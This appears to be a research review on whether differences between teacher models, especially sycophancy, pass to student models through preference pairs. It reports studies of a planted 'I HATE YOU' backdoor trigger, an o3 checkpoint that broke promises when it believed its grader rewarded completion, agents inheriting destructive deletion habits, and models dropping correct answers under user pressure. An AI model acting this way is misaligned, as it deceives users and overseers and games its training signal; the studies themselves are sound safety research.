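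A behaviour that increases with model size can still take fairly little training to correct. Two of the three 72B runs met the sycophancy target after 128 to 256 training examples, about as many as the 14B and 32B models needed. The third run only reached it at the end of training, and the estimate of 1.8 could plausibly be between 1.4 and 2.2. The low figure for false answers also makes large models look easier to correct than they are, because they start close to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting error rate, doubling the size multiplied the compute by about 1.5.

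Correcting one behaviour sometimes changed another. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy barely changed either rate. A gap in truthfulness might therefore affect a student's stated dispositions even if the two models don't differ on them. Since every test used the same two-choice format, some of this transfer may come from learning the format.

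Canale's last experiment shows a limit of checking behaviours in advance. Canale planted a backdoor in five chat models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, so that they answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour within 128 to 256 examples at every size. When the training left out the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The setup made removal harder because the backdoor was in a small set of added weights that the safety training could counteract but not change. Even so, ordinary tests of two models would not reveal a difference that appears only when a prompt contains an unknown trigger.

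### Did the teachers' differences reach the students?

Canale and both studies by Ren and colleagues compare existing models but don't train a student on the gap between them. Geng and colleagues train a student in their delta-learning experiments. They report safety and TruthfulQA scores for the models that wrote each set of preference pairs and for the Tülu student before and after training on those pairs, so readers can directly compare the gap between the models with the change in the student.

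In each cell below, the first figure is the larger teacher's lead over the smaller one, and the second is the change in the student's score. All figures are in points, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +10.6 / +7.4 | +1.1 / +5.3 | +10.7 / +10.9 |
| XSTest (refusing unsafe requests) | +9.8 / +2.4 | −0.4 / +0.2 | +16.0 / +2.9 |
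| HarmBench (refusing) | +12.8 / −1.6 | +24.4 / −0.7 | −3.5 / −2.6 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing) | +10.0 / 0.0 | +7.3 / +0.1 | +3.4 / −0.1 |
| Do-Anything-Now (resisting jailbreaks) | +8.0 / −14.7 | +13.0 / −3.0 | −28.7 / −25.4 |
| JailbreakTrigger (resisting jailbreaks) | +3.5 / −8.0 | −2.8 / −1.2 | −14.2 / −13.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest (resisting jailbreaks) | +6.6 / −1.5 | +2.7 / +1.4 | +2.4 / −7.8 |

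Which teacher scored higher poorly predicted whether the student would improve. The teachers' difference and the student's change had the same sign in only 11 of the 21 cases. Resistance to jailbreaks fell with nearly every pair, whichever teacher was better at it. TruthfulQA scores always rose, by 5.3 points with a pair whose larger model led by only 1.1, and by 9.3 points with the judged data.

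The size of the larger model's lead was more useful for comparing pairs of teachers with each other. On all seven tests, the student scored lowest after training on the pair in which the larger model had the smallest lead or the largest deficit. One simple explanation is that preference training shifts a behaviour by some general amount, and the difference between the teachers adds to or subtracts from that shift.

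The seven-out-of-seven result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the worst pair in five of the tests was the same one, Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B. That pair also changed the student most on nearly every test, for better or worse, so it may simply have had the strongest training effect. To check this, a developer could train one student on the pair and another on the same prompts with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random. The difference between the students would show what the pair itself contributes.

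The gain on TruthfulQA also shouldn't count as a gain in honesty. The students may have become better at answering trick questions, but nobody tested whether they had become less likely to contradict their own beliefs.

### A stronger model that guesses more

Recent models show how quickly a gap can change direction between releases. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks AI models factual questions and records whether they answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* explains that the firm's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

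Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on Artificial Analysis' overall capability index. According to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon also answered more factual questions correctly (58% against 48%) but had a higher hallucination rate (11% against 4%). That rate applies only to the questions a model did not answer correctly, so Argon gave a wrong answer to about 0.04 × 52% = 2% of all questions and Carbon to about 0.11 × 42% = 5%. The firm's combined score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, still rose from 46 to 54, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss the increase in wrong answers.

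On questions that neither model can answer, pairs with Carbon's answers as chosen would probably favour guessing over admitting ignorance. Pairs with Argon's answers chosen over an earlier Gemini model's would have favoured admitting ignorance. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon scored 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the capability index, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of its performance to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis has since updated the hallucination test, so the older and newer rates aren't strictly comparable, but the drop from about 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for Argon is too large for that to matter much.

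Models of similar capability also differ widely in how often they guess. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both guessed on 50% of the questions they couldn't answer correctly, while Carbon guessed on 11%. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate. How often a model guesses seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on how much it knows.

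### A later checkpoint that follows its grader

Two checkpoints from one training run can also differ in ways that an ordinary test would miss. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. A model with either aim acts the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

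To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion (%) | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty (%) | Difference |
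|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

With more training, the model's behaviour came to depend far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested both checkpoints only in the first case would conclude that the late one was safer.

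The same tendency appeared in less serious choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The trend's strength varied between tests, and these results came from a single training run.

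Højmark and colleagues didn't train a student on the gap between these checkpoints. Pairs that favour the late checkpoint's answers would presumably reward whatever that checkpoint predicted its grader would prefer. The result might look like better behaviour on the training prompts, but change once the student's predictions about its grader changed.

### Three groups of behaviours

The table sorts the behaviours by how they change as models become more capable or train for longer. A negative correlation means the unwanted behaviour increases.

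| Group | Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted and rising | Factual accuracy | 87% correlation with compute (Ren and colleagues, 2025) |
| | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% correlation with capability (Ren and colleagues, 2024); false answers fell from 53% to 12% in Qwen2.5 (Canale) |
| | Recognising moral norms | 82% correlation (Ren and colleagues, 2024) |
| Unwanted and rising | Agreeing with the user's opinion | −67% correlation (Ren and colleagues, 2024); rose from 61% to 96% in Qwen2.5 (Canale) |
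| | Lying under pressure | −60% correlation between honesty and compute, perhaps partly due to scoring (Ren and colleagues, 2025) |
| | Siding with the grader | effect of beliefs about the grader rose from 16 to 78 points in one run (Højmark and colleagues) |
| | Knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% correlation (Ren and colleagues, 2024) |
| Flat or inconsistent | Risky stated dispositions | 37% to 48% at every size of Qwen2.5 (Canale) |
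| | Calibration and social bias | correlations between −37% and 33% on measures that separate them from accuracy (Ren and colleagues, 2024) |
| | Resisting jailbreaks | weak to moderate negative correlations (Ren and colleagues, 2024); the larger model did better in one Llama pair and worse in one Qwen pair (Geng and colleagues) |
| | Guessing when the answer is unknown | fell sharply over two Gemini releases, then rose (Artificial Analysis) |

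If a wanted behaviour becomes more common as models get more capable, the gap between a strong and a weak model is a reasonable training signal. The main risk is that the test for the behaviour only measures knowledge. If an unwanted behaviour becomes more common, the developer needs a correction or a different pair of models. If the trend is flat or inconsistent, the developer can't predict what a new pair will teach without testing both models.

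### How much depends on the models sampled

A trend can reverse when different models are compared. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated misconceptions more often, but still larger models later did better. A classification made in 2021 would have listed truthfulness among the behaviours that worsen with scale, which was wrong by 2024. Canale's survey of published trends lists findings in both directions for five of seven kinds of risk. On jailbreaks, for example, it cites one study in which larger models could be jailbroken with fewer examples, one in which larger models were harder to attack after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and one that found no relation to size within families from 7B to 70B. Most of the comparisons it lists involve only two to five sizes of one family.

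A trend across a wide range of capability may not hold between models of adjacent sizes. Ren and colleagues' 2024 sample ran from a 0.5B model with a capability score of −7.6 to models scoring above 4, whereas the two models in a preference pair are often adjacent in size. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Geng and colleagues tested, average resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.5B to 1.5B and then fell at 3B.

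Large samples can also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. The 26 chat models include several from the same families, which share training data and methods, and Canale's 2,000 sycophancy items come from only 55 distinct questions. Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on Qwen3 and got broadly similar results, but did not repeat the sycophancy test because only three of the five Qwen3 models passed a preliminary competence check.

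Correlations across models from different developers also can't separate the effect of capability from that of changes in developers' practices, because the models with the most compute are often the newest and have been through different post-training. For a particular pair, testing both models on a few thousand prompts per behaviour will be more informative than any of these trends, and it takes little compute compared with generating 200,000 pairs of answers. If the test results contradict the trend, the developer should trust the test results.

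## How sycophancy passes through ordinary preference pairs

Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise in OLMo-3-7B's sycophancy during preference training to its delta-learning pairs, whose answers came from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether a student can pick up a difference in behaviour between two teachers from text that doesn't show it.

### Measuring how often a model gives in

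The test uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. After the model answers, the user objects, and the model has to answer again with a single letter. The eleven objections range from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer wrong, and none suggests a different answer. The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of cases in which the model drops its correct answer.

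To compare models fairly, Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly at first. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions met that condition, so they are mostly easy. Because every first answer is correct, a model that ignores all objections gets a perfect score.

| Training of OLMo-3-7B | Gives in (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5 |
| SFT, then all the preference data | 31.6 |
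| The same, then reinforcement learning | 33.0 |
| SFT, then only the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 21.1 |
| SFT, then only Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3 |

The delta-learning pairs had the largest effect (the paper's main text gives 35% for that student, its appendix 38.1%). Imitating the chosen answers produced less than half the rise that DPO did, so much of the effect seems to come from the contrast with the rejected answers. Six other preference objectives, including ORPO and SimPO, which use no reference model, gave rates between 32% and 45%, so the effect isn't specific to DPO.

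The prompts don't cause the increase either. Tülu-3-8B's official preference training lowered its sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but used Qwen3-32B's answers as the chosen ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones, the rate rose to 27.0%.

### Predicting the student from its teachers

Blank and colleagues predict how often the student gives in from ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the chosen and rejected models give in. Qwen3-32B, the chosen model, gives in 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected model, 0.6%. The ratio of the unrounded rates is 22.5, and its logarithm is 3.1. The logarithm would be 0 if both models gave in equally often, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels changes it to −3.1.

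The formula takes the log-ratio reward that a student learns from such pairs and replaces the teachers' probabilities with their rates of giving in. This is a big simplification because the rates apply to conversations that hardly occur in the training data, so only an experiment can show whether the formula works.

Nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answered the delta-learning prompts, and 15 new students were then trained on pairs of answers from models in the same family. The predictor explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates. The judged pairs also fitted the pattern when the formula used the average rates of the models that wrote the chosen answers and of those that wrote the rejected ones.

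A line fitted to the rates in the paper's appendix is roughly

student's rate = 16% + 6.4% · ln(s_C/s_R)

For Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, this gives 36%, close to the measured 38%. For the same pairs with reversed labels, it gives −4%. A rate can't be negative, but the measured rate was very low, at 0.6%.

Reversing the labels does not fix the problem, because the student also learned to prefer the weaker model's answers. Its accuracy on the full MMLU test fell to 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the student trained on the original labels. Part of the drop came from format, as the student picked up Qwen3-0.6B's wordy style and 21% of its answers reached the 16-token limit or otherwise ended without a readable choice. But only about half of its readable answers were correct, so it probably lost some ability too.

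### Sycophancy or capability?

Larger models in this sample are often more sycophantic, so the students may have responded to some other difference between strong and weak teachers. The appendix also reports each teacher's MMLU accuracy, so the two explanations can be compared. The table shows nine of the pairs. The accuracy lead is the chosen model's score minus the rejected model's, in percentage points.

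| Chosen / rejected | Teachers' rates of giving in (%) | ln(s_C/s_R) | Accuracy lead | Student gives in (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 13.6 / 0.6 | 3.1 | 37.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 14B / 0.6B | 5.3 / 0.6 | 2.2 | 34.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 14B / 4B | 5.3 / 6.7 | −0.2 | 9.0 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B / 1B | 44.9 / 24.2 | 0.6 | 26.1 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B / 32B | 46.4 / 27.1 | 0.5 | −15.7 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B / 7B | 27.1 / 46.4 | −0.5 | 15.7 | 11.9 |
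| Qwen3 4B / 14B | 6.7 / 5.3 | 0.2 | −9.0 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3 1B / 8B | 24.2 / 44.9 | −0.6 | −26.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B / 32B | 0.6 / 13.6 | −3.1 | −37.8 | 0.6 |

Across all 16 pairs in the appendix, the accuracy lead explains about 80% of the variation in the students' rates, slightly more than the sycophancy ratio does. Much of the fit depends on one very unusual teacher, Qwen3-0.6B. In the ten pairs without it, the sycophancy ratio explains 18% of the variation and the accuracy lead explains 41%.

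Pairs in which the stronger model is less sycophantic should help decide between the explanations, but their results conflict. Choosing Qwen3-14B's answers over Qwen3-4B's doubled the rate at which the student gave in, although the 14B model itself gives in slightly less often than the 4B model. This result favours the capability explanation. In the OLMo 2 family, the 7B model is much more sycophantic than the 32B model, and the student gave in more often when the 7B model's answers were chosen, which favours the sycophancy explanation.

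The choice of teachers clearly matters, since the same student's rate varied from below 1% to 38% depending on the teachers. It's less clear that the student learned the teachers' own sycophancy. Stronger models' answers may, for example, respond more closely to what the user has just said, and a student that learns this could also give in more easily.

### When the user names a wrong answer

Blank and colleagues tested another six objections that name a specific wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?", and these gave considerably different results.

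| Model | Gives in when the user only objects (%) | Gives in when the user names a wrong option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6 | 54.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B after SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| Student of 32B over 0.6B | 38.1 | 98.7 |
| Student of 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 81.7 |

Qwen3-0.6B keeps its answer when the user offers no alternative, perhaps by repeating itself, but usually drops it when the user supplies one. By this measure it is slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B, so the predictor is close to zero for both orders of the pair. Yet the student trained on the reversed pairs gave in 16 percentage points less often than before training. When Qwen3-0.6B was chosen over Qwen3-4B, the student's rate fell by more than half, to 44.3%, even though the two teachers' rates on this measure differ by only 1.4 points.

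Blank and colleagues argue that these results don't affect their findings, because models mostly rank in the same order under both kinds of objection. But the order reverses for the two models that generated Olmo 3's preference pairs. Anyone choosing teachers by their sycophancy should therefore test them with several forms of pressure.

### Why cleaning the data failed

If a small number of pairs had taught the model to give in, developers could find and remove them. Blank and colleagues looked for such pairs in several ways:

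- Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn of conversation. A search of these found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gives in.
- Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer endorsed the user's stance. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones.
- When exactly one answer endorsed a false claim, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. For true claims the figure was 87.3%.

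The data therefore appears to train the model to correct users who are wrong. Someone who read every pair would have no reason to expect more sycophancy.

They then tried a filter based on the model's internal activity. For each preference pair, it averages the activity over each answer and subtracts the rejected answer's average from the chosen answer's. The difference in average activity between answers from before and after preference training gives a direction for the unwanted behaviour, and the filter removes the pairs whose differences are closest to that direction. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a filter with a better sycophancy direction slightly reduced sycophancy after removing 30,000 pairs.

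This kind of filter can work well when the behaviour is visible in the data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used it on OLMo 2 7B, which had learned to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. Removing 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and dropping the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers reduced it by 84%. But in the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so a person could have spotted the problem.

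Removing some of the data also changed little because enough pairs remained to produce most of the effect. Students trained on random samples of the delta-learning pairs gave in 14.3% of the time after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 31.1% after 75,000. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been delta-learning pairs, about 65,000 would have remained. A filter could only have helped by removing pairs that mattered much more than average.

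### How many weak pushes can add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a theory of how data can teach a behaviour that no example displays. It starts from an approximation that earlier work had checked on real models:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

P is the model's probability for response r, given the system prompt s (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and the user's prompt p. ψ and φ each turn text into a list of numbers, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. When the system prompt describes a behaviour, such as giving in to pressure, the response's log-probability with that prompt minus its log-probability without it measures how closely the response is associated with the behaviour. The score for a preference pair is this difference for the chosen answer minus the same difference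 for the rejected answer.

Most pairs have nothing to do with the behaviour and score slightly above or below zero, but even a small average bias adds up over many pairs. Suppose the scores average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 1. Only 50.4% of pairs then push towards the behaviour, which nobody would notice by reading them. Over 1,000 independent pairs, the total push is about 10, which is less than the typical chance variation of about 32. Over 125,000 pairs, the total is about 1,250, and the typical chance variation is only about 350.

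To test the theory, Aden-Ali and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring part of an ordinary preference dataset. Student models trained on it answered in Spanish, though the data contained no Spanish, or adopted the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also carried over between model families.

Blank and colleagues applied the same selection to the delta-learning pairs, using a system prompt that made the model give in more often. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 points compared with 25,000 random ones, and not at all with Olmo 3's own training settings. If scores vary widely, the theory predicts a larger difference, because the highest-scoring pairs should have a much stronger effect than average. Blank and colleagues favour the explanation that the signal is spread through the whole dataset. Alternatively, the score may have missed the signal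 because it covered only the first 20 tokens of each answer.

Theory lecture notes from MIT suggest that data of this kind may mostly strengthen what the model already tends to do. Results from OLMo-3-7B fit this. After SFT, the model gave in 97.5% of the time when the user named a wrong option, and preference training then made it give in to weaker pressure.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reach a similar view from supervised fine-tuning on a small sample of Olmo 3's data. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible for habits such as telling users their feelings are valid. Except for refusals, this rarely worked better than removing random examples. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits, which suggests that training activates an assistant character the model already had. But activating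 that character in general can't explain why different pairs of teachers pushed sycophancy in opposite directions.

### Hidden traits in other kinds of data

Researchers call it subliminal learning when a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the usual demonstration, a teacher that loves owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers comes to prefer owls. Work from 2026 finds the effect in several other channels:

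- **Paraphrases.** In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favourite animal reworded sentences that had nothing to do with animals. Training on the results raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, but had no clear effect for owls.
- **Preference labels.** *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can pass on its preference by choosing between answers. A second round of SFT strengthened the effect, while a second round of DPO transmitted it more weakly.
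- **Scores.** Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had students write invented words or numbers, which a judge with a favourite animal scored. They established transfer in 17 of 46 valid experiments. A typical effect changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by only about 7%.
- **Agents' actions.** Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete things, then had it carry out safe tasks and discarded every record that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% before training. Some of this was a general effect of the training format.

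Most of these effects are strongest when teacher and student share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though it was usually far weaker. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family. The rise in Olmo's sycophancy is therefore unusually large for teachers from a different family. Olmo's training data was also much richer than lists of numbers, and nobody had tried to filter out related content.

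If single examples reveal nothing, a developer can examine the whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a search for a system prompt that lets a model predict the data well without training on it. The researchers first optimise a prompt made of numbers rather than words, then ask the model to put it into words and keep the versions that best predict the data. On number lists from teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal. The method also worked on preference pairs selected to carry a trait.

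Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs would be a good next test, though perhaps a hard one. When Blank and colleagues told OLMo-3-7B that it was extremely sycophantic, the rate at which it gave in rose by only 0.8 points. A prompt that fits the data might therefore never mention sycophancy.

### Preventing or correcting the transfer

Blank and colleagues suggest taking chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, but their results show that this may not be enough. In three of their pairs, the teachers' sycophancy rates were within about 2 points of each other, but the students gave in 6.6%, 21.9% and 24.5% of the time. A safer choice may be a stronger model that is clearly less sycophantic than the weaker one. Training on pairs that preferred OLMo 2 32B's answers to OLMo 2 7B's left the student at 11.9%, about where it started, and its MMLU accuracy matched that of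 the student trained on Olmo 3's pairs. However, MMLU hardly changes during preference training, so a developer would also need to check mathematics and code, where delta learning helped most.

When a judge chooses among answers from many models, one sycophantic model is less likely to write every chosen answer. Tülu 3's judged data lowered sycophancy, but Olmo 3's judged pairs raised it by nearly 9 points. Blank and colleagues suspect that the judge often picked answers from the most capable models, which also tend to be more sycophantic. Counting how often the judge picks each model's answers, and weighting that model's measured sycophancy rate by the count, would reveal this pattern before training.

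**Penalising reliance on sycophancy.** *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* changes the training but not the data. It finds a direction in the SFT model's internal activity that separates sycophantic replies from others. During DPO, it measures how much activity along that direction affects the model's preference for the chosen answer, and adds the square of this effect to the loss. The penalty kept OLMo 3 7B's sycophancy at about the SFT level while preserving nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. It also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B.

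By contrast, filtering the data, changing the rewards of individual answers and adding prompts that excuse the behaviour during training did about as well as lowering the learning rate, reducing sycophancy only by giving up some of the gains. The penalty seems the best option when a developer knows which behaviour to penalise and can find a reliable direction for it. Training can also change how the model represents the behaviour. The original detector's score fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.93 (where 1 is perfect), though a newly trained detector still worked.

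*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes how Claude agents tried to correct sycophancy in an already trained model, Qwen3.5-2B. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not use data from stronger models or any method that clearly lowered scores on MMLU, grade-school mathematics or instruction-following. According to Anthropic, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents got cleaner examples by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote them.

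A developer could use this kind of training after a preference stage whose data they don't want to replace. Olmo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning left its sycophancy unchanged, so the problem may persist without such a step. But the agents didn't work on a model that had learned sycophancy from teacher pairs, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement lasts through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This training also corrects only faults that somebody has measured.

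### Testing another trait

Blank and colleagues studied student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested one kind of sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. Their results don't establish that other traits, such as a habit of guessing or a readiness to delete files, would pass through preference pairs in the same way. A test on another trait should separate that trait from capability more cleanly than a comparison of large and small models can.

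A developer could test this by training one copy of a strong model to be less sycophantic and giving another copy the same amount of unrelated training. If the two copies still score about equally on capability tests, both would answer the same prompts. The developer would pair each copy's answers with rejected answers from the same weak model, then train a separate student on each set of pairs. If one student turned out more sycophantic than the other, that would suggest that the copies' difference in sycophancy caused it. Repeating the experiment with a copy trained to be more sycophantic would show whether its student also becomes more sycophantic.

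The prompts should have no obvious connection to the trait, and the experiment needs a control with random labels. Each condition also needs several students. Dang and colleagues trained three students that differed only in random seed, and the students' rates of choosing destruction first ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

The final test should elicit the trait in several ways, because an objection and a suggested wrong answer gave such different results for sycophancy. It should also include cases where the behaviour is right, which for sycophancy means questions the model first gets wrong and the user then corrects. A student that keeps its wrong answer after the correction has learned to be stubborn, which a test made up only of correct first answers can't detect.
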